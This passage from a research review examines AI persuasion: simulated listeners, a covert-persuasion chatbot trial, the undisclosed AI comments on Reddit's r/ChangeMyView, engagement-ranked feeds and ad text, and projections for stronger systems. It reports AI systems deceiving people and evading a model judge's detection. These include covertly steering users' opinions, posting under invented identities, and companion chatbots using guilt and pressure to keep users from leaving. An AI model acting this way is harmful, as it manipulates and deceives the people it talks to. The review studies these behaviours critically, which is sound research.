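The combination did not eliminate misaligned strategies, and it reduced coercion more than distortion. The same language model played the juror, identified the misaligned strategies and imposed the penalties. A sender could therefore have learned to avoid only the strategies that model detects, and the model's count of misaligned strategies would not include the ones it missed.

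### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

A simulated listener is a proxy for a real person, so training can exploit its errors. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (June 2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared simulated listeners with real people, who rated their belief after every message from GPT-5. In a sample of 84 conversations, 44 people hardly changed their belief. The other 40 tended to change theirs a lot early on and then return partway to their original view.

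The researchers tested three simulated listeners. The first was a language model told to play the role, and the second was also given a description of how the disputed claim related to other beliefs. The third combined a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and updates it by a fixed rule, with a language model that interpreted messages and wrote replies.

As a check, the researchers tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated a sentence stating that the claim was true, or that it was false. The table shows how much further it moved each listener than GPT-5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and where it ranked against five leading models.

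| Simulated listener | Extra movement from repetition | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | +0.076 | 2nd |
| Language model with belief structure | +0.098 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 6th |

In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the belief of the listener, an ordinary language model, only from 0.027 to 0.030, while repetition moved it to 0.92. Using that listener to choose or train a persuader could yield one that just repeats itself.

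The Bayesian network gave a more plausible ranking, but there is still little evidence that it can stand in for people. Another language model rated the network's conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100, compared with 65 for the ordinary language model). But the three listeners had almost identical average errors, 0.143 to 0.145, when the researchers used them to predict how particular people's beliefs would change. The researchers also did not test the naive persuader on people.

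Given these results, it is uncertain how well the juror experiment's findings would apply to humans. Its juror was also a language model playing a role, and a model trained to follow instructions may be more easily persuaded by "I urge you to update your belief" than a person would be. In the British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, so inventing claims might work less well on real listeners than it did on the simulated juror.

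Still, what works on a model of people can also work on real people. In those trials, reward-model selection made some of the persuaders more effective. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. The product descriptions that did better with simulated customers also made real people more likely to buy.

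## Field evidence on AI persuasion in everyday use

Researchers paid participants for nearly all the persuasive conversations described so far. Outside a study, a chatbot can argue about a policy only if the subject comes up, and people mostly ask chatbots about other things. The most careful field experiment to date found much weaker persuasion under these conditions.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

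For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants earned money for using the chatbot on tasks such as planning trips, which gave them time to get used to it.

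The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction, but in the final survey another chatbot openly argued against the person's view on UBI.
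- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction, and the conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

Every participant earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The covert chatbot was instructed to watch for topics such as jobs, taxes and automation, and to add one or two sentences about universal basic income (UBI) at most once per conversation. An automated search refined the wording of these instructions, scoring them on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised UBI and on the balance between the two sides, but not on how much they changed anyone's mind.

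| Effect on attitudes to UBI (95% interval) | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the yes-or-no result is compatible with no effect. In seven weekly surveys during the treatment, the researchers detected no effect and no clear sign of one building up. They had planned another survey four weeks after the treatment ended but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so the trial didn't measure how long either effect lasted.

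### How much of the gap comes from scarce exposure

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mention UBI. To give the chatbot more chances to raise it, the researchers added an economics story to the top of each user's daily news digest on 9 September, and put suggested topics about the economy and personal finance on the home page on 16 September. All three groups got both changes to keep the comparison fair.

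By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention. The chatbot would not have reached that share in eight weeks without help, since at the earlier pace it would have taken another 11 weeks.

If the instruction affected only people who encountered a mention, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues preregistered a stricter version of this calculation, which counts only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

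The overt conversation therefore had about ten times the effect that covert persuasion had on the whole group, and about five times the effect that covert persuasion had on the people it reached. Limited exposure explains a factor of two in this difference, and the remaining factor of five is unexplained.

### Why the mentions did so little

Timing probably explains part of the rest. The final survey measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last seen a mention days or weeks earlier. Effects measured in the laboratory also fade over time. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers looked at people who had a conversation suited to UBI within 24 hours of the survey. After the researchers adjusted for exposure, the covert effect in this group was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. For conversations within seven days, it was 0.087.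 These figures are imprecise, and people who often discuss money or work may differ from others.

The covert messages were also weak. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and included them in answers to questions about something else. Its arguments against UBI were especially mild, and it often conceded UBI's benefits first. It moved UBI's supporters by 0.022 standard deviations and opponents by 0.057, whereas the overt chat moved supporters by 0.42 and opponents by 0.22. Supporters were evidently open to persuasion, so the milder arguments are the likelier reason that the covert chatbot moved them less than opponents.

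More persuasive conversations per person might have increased the effect, but this trial can't show whether they would have. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the group with more. However, if each persuasive conversation contributed equally to the overall effect, the expected difference between the groups would be only about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for this trial to detect.

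The choice of issue does not explain the weak result. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, and the overt conversation showed that those views could change. UBI also offered more openings than most issues, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A covert campaign on a prominent, divisive issue would probably do worse because it would have fewer openings and people's opinions would be firmer.

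An earlier test on the same service shows that hidden instructions can work when people do discuss the subject. During the introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health and to steer web searches toward supporting evidence. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and the 0.168 is not directly comparable with the 0.36 because the topic and comparison group differed. Still, the result suggests that a hidden instruction could have a much larger effect than the brief UBI mentions did.

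A company could tell its chatbot to argue longer or more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations). They were also a little less willing to recommend or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the others. Participants had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers. The trial also did not test a model trained to persuade, rather than just instructed to, which a company could use.

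### The cost of getting people to listen

Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The results fit this division. In the field trial, about half the covert group received an argument, and it was usually brief and easy to ignore.

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated what it would cost a campaign to get people to talk with a chatbot and to persuade them. They first found that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by roughly 13 percentage points at first, and roughly 5 points remained about a month later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to measure the cost of getting someone to talk with a chatbot.

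| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect, but not the chatbot's, to allow for the difference between a survey and real life. They cut the video's effect to 1% of its measured size, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. They acknowledge that leaving the chatbot's effect at full size may overstate it.

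If both effects are discounted equally, the video would be 48 to 74 times cheaper. People who choose to talk with a chatbot may be more attentive than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller discount. But if the video keeps 14% of its effect, the chatbot costs more even if its own effect isn't discounted at all.

Reaching enough people is another problem. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 to talk to the chatbot, only 73 wrote it at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming the conversations were as persuasive as they were in the laboratory.

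### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 comments there without disclosing that AI had written them.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that generated 16 candidate replies to each post, used a language model to rank them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, it also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history.

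The headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* describes the AI posts as three to six times more persuasive than humans. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. These figures come from a preliminary draft and concern people who had asked for opposing arguments, so they were already willing to hear them. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's view moved or how long the change lasted.

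After the experiment became public, moderators released the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the tactics in 1,532 of them.

| Label | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Appeal to an outside source | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
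| Vivid cases used as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |
| Claim to an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Suppressing or dismissing contrary evidence (confirmation bias) | 24.4% |

If the labels are right, almost two-thirds of the comments relied on experiences that the AI could not have had. But some labels were broad, and one comment counted as targeting the other person's identity because it mentioned teenagers. Two people closely checked the labels for cognitive biases, but the examples they checked had also been used to improve the labelling instructions, so accuracy on new comments is probably lower than the reported figure of about 95%. The paper's abstract singles out confirmation bias as especially common, although four of the other seven biases appeared more often.

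The rates are hard to attribute to a specific cause. The released data don't show which model or set of instructions produced each comment, and the system posted only the winner of each tournament, so the rates partly reflect which comments the judging model picked. Jaidka and Ahmed report that human comments on the forum appeal to authority less often, but their figures for human comments come from other studies, not the same discussions. Frequent disagreement is also expected on a forum where users invite it. The analysis did not test which tactics earned deltas, so it doesn't show what persuaded people.

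The experiment drew strong ethical objections. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) lists invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected that nobody had consented to take part or to have personal details inferred, and that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether users could still trust that they were talking to people. Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

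The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that they had checked every comment for harm. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) cites warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but it also called the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. Linch calls the study unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since a malicious persuader would lie too.

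### The dispute over missing real-world effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no visible results from campaigns' and governments' use of AI to persuade, though such results should have appeared by now if AI persuades as well in the world as in the laboratory. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five, none of which drew much engagement from real audiences.

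Tadepalli's explanation is that study participants are willing and give long messages their full attention. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The election result is Tadepalli's weakest evidence, because many things affect votes and polling errors, and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation. The texting campaign is more informative. If 1.7% of voters reply and a conversation moves each of them by 10 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted is 0.17 points. That is too small to see in an election result, so the lack of a visible swing is compatible with conversations that work as well as they do in the laboratory. The reply rate does support the claim that few such conversations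 take place.

Covert operations pose a different problem because their operators try to avoid detection. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those may be the clumsiest. Reddit removed some of the accounts used in the r/ChangeMyView experiment for breaking its terms of service, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it ended.

The lack of detected campaigns is stronger evidence that none exist if observers were likely to notice one. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that an effective covert campaign exists. Finding none lowers that chance to 9% if observers would notice such a campaign 90% of the time, but only to 41% if they would notice it 30% of the time.

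Linch estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a median person and a median professional. He gives the apparent lack of real-world impact more weight than the experiments, so his estimate is less reliable if much of that impact could be hidden.

Secrecy can't explain every case where no effect has been found. Political campaigns and advertisers that use AI openly can measure their results and have good reason to publicize successes. A hidden operation that moved a whole electorate by 10 points would show up in opinion polls, even if nobody could identify the cause. Any undetected campaigns are more likely to have shifted opinion by a point or less, or to have concentrated on small groups that national polls hardly measure.

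## Field experiments on feeds, advertisements and companion apps

The chatbot trials suggest that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Companies that run social media feeds, sell advertisements or offer AI companions already optimize for attention, which they can measure directly in clicks, replies and minutes of use. Experiments on these products show that this optimization increases attention, but its effects on belief are much less consistent.

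### How engagement ranking works

When a user opens a feed, a program collects candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each one. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score:

score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's formula for scoring posts used ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. X, as Twitter is now called, still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the code, counts about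 sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and reporting the post −234. Rare actions get larger weights partly because their probabilities are so small.

Suppose the program has to rank a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative claim. The user would enjoy the photo but have little to say about it. The claim would irritate the user, who might want to correct it.

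| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
| Provocative claim | 2% | 8% | 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.41 |

The claim comes first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. It would still come first after X's discount for accounts the user doesn't follow, which multiplies its score by 0.75, to 0.31. But a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user would report the claim takes off 0.234 before the discount, which lowers the final score to 0.13 and puts the photo first. Irritation therefore helps a post only if it leads to replies rather than reports. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 formula also gave negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. It added that platforms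 change their weights often.

Feed ranking is probably the largest optimization against human attention now in use. The model that predicts engagement is a proxy, like those in the image experiments, but data from users' real behaviour continually correct it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), X users viewed an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, about 360 users view as many posts in a day as there were conversations behind the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to select persuasive replies. Large platforms have many millions of users. X's program also starts from a few thousand candidate posts for each request, compared with 12 or 20 drafts in the persuasion trials.

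Companies also use A/B tests to find ranking formulas that keep users coming back, but these formulas can only select from posts that people have already written.

### What the ranking selects

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations.

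| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But users wanted the political tweets in that feed less than those in the chronological feed. Comparing the ranked feed with recent tweets from the accounts users followed helps separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choice of whom to follow.

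The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Choosing the less hostile tweet whenever two had equal ratings reduced this problem. The pool held only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with thousands of candidate tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

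This study compared tweets at one moment and did not change anyone's feed. Participants felt worse about their opponents just after reading a tweet, but the ratings can't show whether the feeling lasted.

### Experiments that changed the feed

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

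Guess and colleagues report that the chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms and how active they were. It also showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil language on Facebook. People's political attitudes did not detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes two related experiments with Meta, one that reduced reshared posts and one that reduced posts from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes.

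In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

Switching to the algorithmic feed increased these people's engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. For people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions.

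In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues recruited X users and gave them a browser extension that changed only their exposure to hostile political posts. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days either moving hostile posts far down the feed or adding extra ones. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

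| Study and change | People and duration | Effect on activity | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: algorithm off | Over 20,000 on each platform; 3 months | Time and activity fell substantially | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 1,206; 7 weeks | Up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | 3,759; 7 weeks | Down 0.06 standard deviations, not significant | None detected |
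| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727; 7 days of changes | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529; 7 days of changes | No significant change | 2.5 degrees colder |

The sizes of the last two effects are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and −4.79 to −0.17. The treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other, yet the estimated effects were similar. A few extra hostile posts may matter more than the removal of many, but the estimates are too imprecise to show this. While using the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when exposure was cut, and about 5 points more when it was raised. This effect was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

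### Why only some changes affected attitudes

Gauthier and colleagues think that an algorithm can have effects that persist after it is switched off. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Most Facebook and Instagram users had similarly spent years with an algorithm before Guess and colleagues turned it off, and they kept the accounts they had come to follow.

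This explanation fits the results, but people on X's chronological feed may have reacted differently because they had deliberately chosen it over the default algorithmic feed. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

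The X and Facebook algorithms also affected content differently. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and cut the share of posts from news outlets by more than half. Switching off Facebook's algorithm increased untrustworthy content but reduced incivility, and these changes may have had opposing effects on attitudes.

Results also depended on which attitudes the researchers measured. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found a change in hostility between supporters of the two parties. Piccardi and colleagues did, probably because they selected posts for the same hostility they were trying to affect. They measured it the day after the changes to the feed ended, so the effect may have been temporary. Opinions about a current investigation or war are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party.

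In these experiments, attention and attitudes did not always change together. On Facebook and Instagram, attention fell without a detectable change in attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings without significantly changing how often they visited the platform or shared or liked posts, and 74% of participants reported that the extension had no effect on their experience. Tuning a feed for engagement is therefore not the same as tuning it to change beliefs, and its political effects may be side effects of the content that holds attention. Someone who controlled a feed could also shift attitudes slightly without any obvious sign in the usual engagement figures.

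All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users and left the rest of the platform unchanged. A platform-wide change could also affect what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, some authors will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has also optimized the wording of advertisements. Its Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to use. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how they trained the tool's model to write text that attracts more clicks.

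The researchers began with past advertisements for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and target audience. In each pair of texts, they treated the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They then trained the language model much as developers train chatbots on human ratings, but used these click comparisons instead and added a penalty for long texts.

In early 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to the new model or to one trained only to imitate good examples. Over ten weeks, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. About 3.3% of views led to a click with the new model, compared with about 3.1% with the other, a relative increase of 6.7%. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be negligible or twice the estimate.

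Better wording may not explain all of the gain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more ad versions, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever versions perform best. Having more versions to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text were no better. The trial measures the combined effect, which is what matters commercially, but not how much of it came from the writing.

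The result also comes from a small model, with 7 billion parameters, that had one round of training on old data. The researchers expect repeated training on the results of the model's own advertisements to let it adapt to new trends. A stronger system could therefore do better, although Facebook's advertising was already highly optimized and easy gains may be scarce.

The researchers measured attention through clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear training signal. They did not ask whether people believed the advertisements. A misleading text could get people to click but put them off buying.

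### Images altered to draw the eye

Laboratory researchers have optimized images to influence where people look, a step that comes before the click. In *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017), Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues used a model that predicts where people will look in a picture. They trained a second network to alter photographs so that the predicted gaze moved toward or away from a chosen object, while keeping the photographs natural-looking.

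The researchers then recorded people's eye movements. The alterations raised the probability of looking at the chosen objects by 43% on average, or lowered it by 22%. For example, a 43% increase would raise the share of viewers who look at an object from 30% to about 43%. How well the method worked depended on what the picture showed.

This is direct evidence that a proxy model can guide visual attention, and an advertiser could use the method to get more people to look at a product. It doesn't show that people remember the object better, like it more or believe anything new about it. In a feed, the altered picture would also have to compete with everything else on the screen.

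### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, and many earn more when people use them for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. In three collections of conversations, users explicitly said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

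The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, which ended with a goodbye the researchers had prepared. In the five commercial apps they expected to be manipulative, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and used no such tactics, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%.

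An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether the tactics work. Participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then said goodbye as instructed. The companion gave one of six replies at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
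| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Pretence of physically holding the user back | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics significantly increased continued use on every measure. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, fits the number of messages people sent after the hint. The hint increased time spent about sixfold, but that was only 82 extra seconds. The polite goodbye gave people almost no reason to answer, so even a small response to the other replies looks large next to it.

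Much of this engagement came from people still trying to leave. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which participants kept writing, and in 75% of them participants repeated that they wanted to go. They answered politely in 43% of the conversations and objected or expressed discomfort in 15%. Everyone in the group that received the hint showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say. Statistical analysis linked continued use to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt.

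Real users might react differently. The participants had met the companion 15 minutes earlier, and they said goodbye because the experiment required it. Someone with a long attachment to a companion might feel more guilt, while someone in a hurry might ignore the message. The experiment also did not measure beliefs, so it shows only that a reply can hold attention a little longer.

The test of the apps can't show how the tactics arose, either. A company might have written them into its instructions, or training on engagement might have favoured them. A model could also have learned them from fictional romances, without being optimized for longer conversations. A company that measured only time per session would have reason to keep the tactics, whatever their origin. But in a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and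 to criticize it to others, so a company that measured whether users stayed for months might not have reason to keep them.

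## Projections to much stronger systems

All the effects measured so far come from systems that stronger ones will replace. In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted on social media that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. His one-sentence post gave no argument, but two earlier essays had given one.

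### The case for much stronger persuasion

In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that many persuasive strategies work only after a lot of trial and error on a particular kind of person. Human persuaders never get enough trials, but an AI system could learn from millions of conversations. In his invented example, a chatbot flusters someone with a question about machine consciousness and then changes the subject. This raises the chance that the person accepts a related argument a week later from 10% to 50%.

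*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, added that persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt is short and its result is easy to record. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, over 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Barnes also pointed out that the effect need not be permanent if the AI can persuade people to trust its advice above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off.

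Kokotajlo and Barnes were both cautious about how likely this was. Kokotajlo expected slow, gradual progress, with defenses improving too. Barnes gave a 15% chance that "highly competent" persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 30% chance to a companion as influential as an opinionated partner, and the same to an assistant that people trust over their friends. She called all these numbers "very made-up".

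AI is already superhuman at persuasion in short text conversations between strangers. Studies published by May 2025 found AI and human persuaders about equal on average, but a year later AI was beating champion debaters. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average.

The fact that AI has outperformed experts doesn't show how much more persuasive it can become. When AI had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters, and a model that already replies in under a second has little to gain from replying faster. The effects also show no clear upward trend. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, the two most persuasive models of 2025 moved people by about 15.5 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two studies of 2026. The issues and control groups differed,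 so there could have been a modest rise, but probably not a steep one.

The image experiments give a better reason to expect that stronger systems could influence people more than current results suggest. At the same perturbation budget, images made using an ordinary vision model had almost no effect on people, while images made using a robust one led them to misreport the animal about 90% of the time. Someone who tested only the ordinary model would have concluded that people were nearly immune to changes of that size. Today's reward models for persuasion could be equally poor proxies for how people respond. But the robust model's changes probably worked by adding parts of the new animal to the picture, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a political opinion.

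### What a more thorough search would gain

The earlier formula for picking the best of n drafts, which assumes that their true effects follow a normal distribution, can also estimate what a larger search would gain:

gain = r · s · E(n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects, r is their correlation with the reward model's scores, and E(n) is the quantity called m earlier. E(n) grows very slowly. The table shows the gain if s is 4 points, also in points.

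| Drafts | E(n) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

Doubling the reward model's accuracy would help as much as increasing the number of drafts from 12 to 1,000, and so would making the drafts twice as varied.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not report r or s separately, but their product can be estimated from the results. If we treat all the selections in a conversation as one, r · s was about 1.4 points for the open models (2.32 / 1.63) and 0.4 for the commercial models in the third experiment (0.80 / 1.87). At those values, choosing from 1,000 drafts would add 4.6 points for the open models and 1.4 for the commercial ones. Better prediction could increase these gains. If r is now 0.2, a perfect reward model (r = 1) would multiply them by five.

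### When more selection backfires

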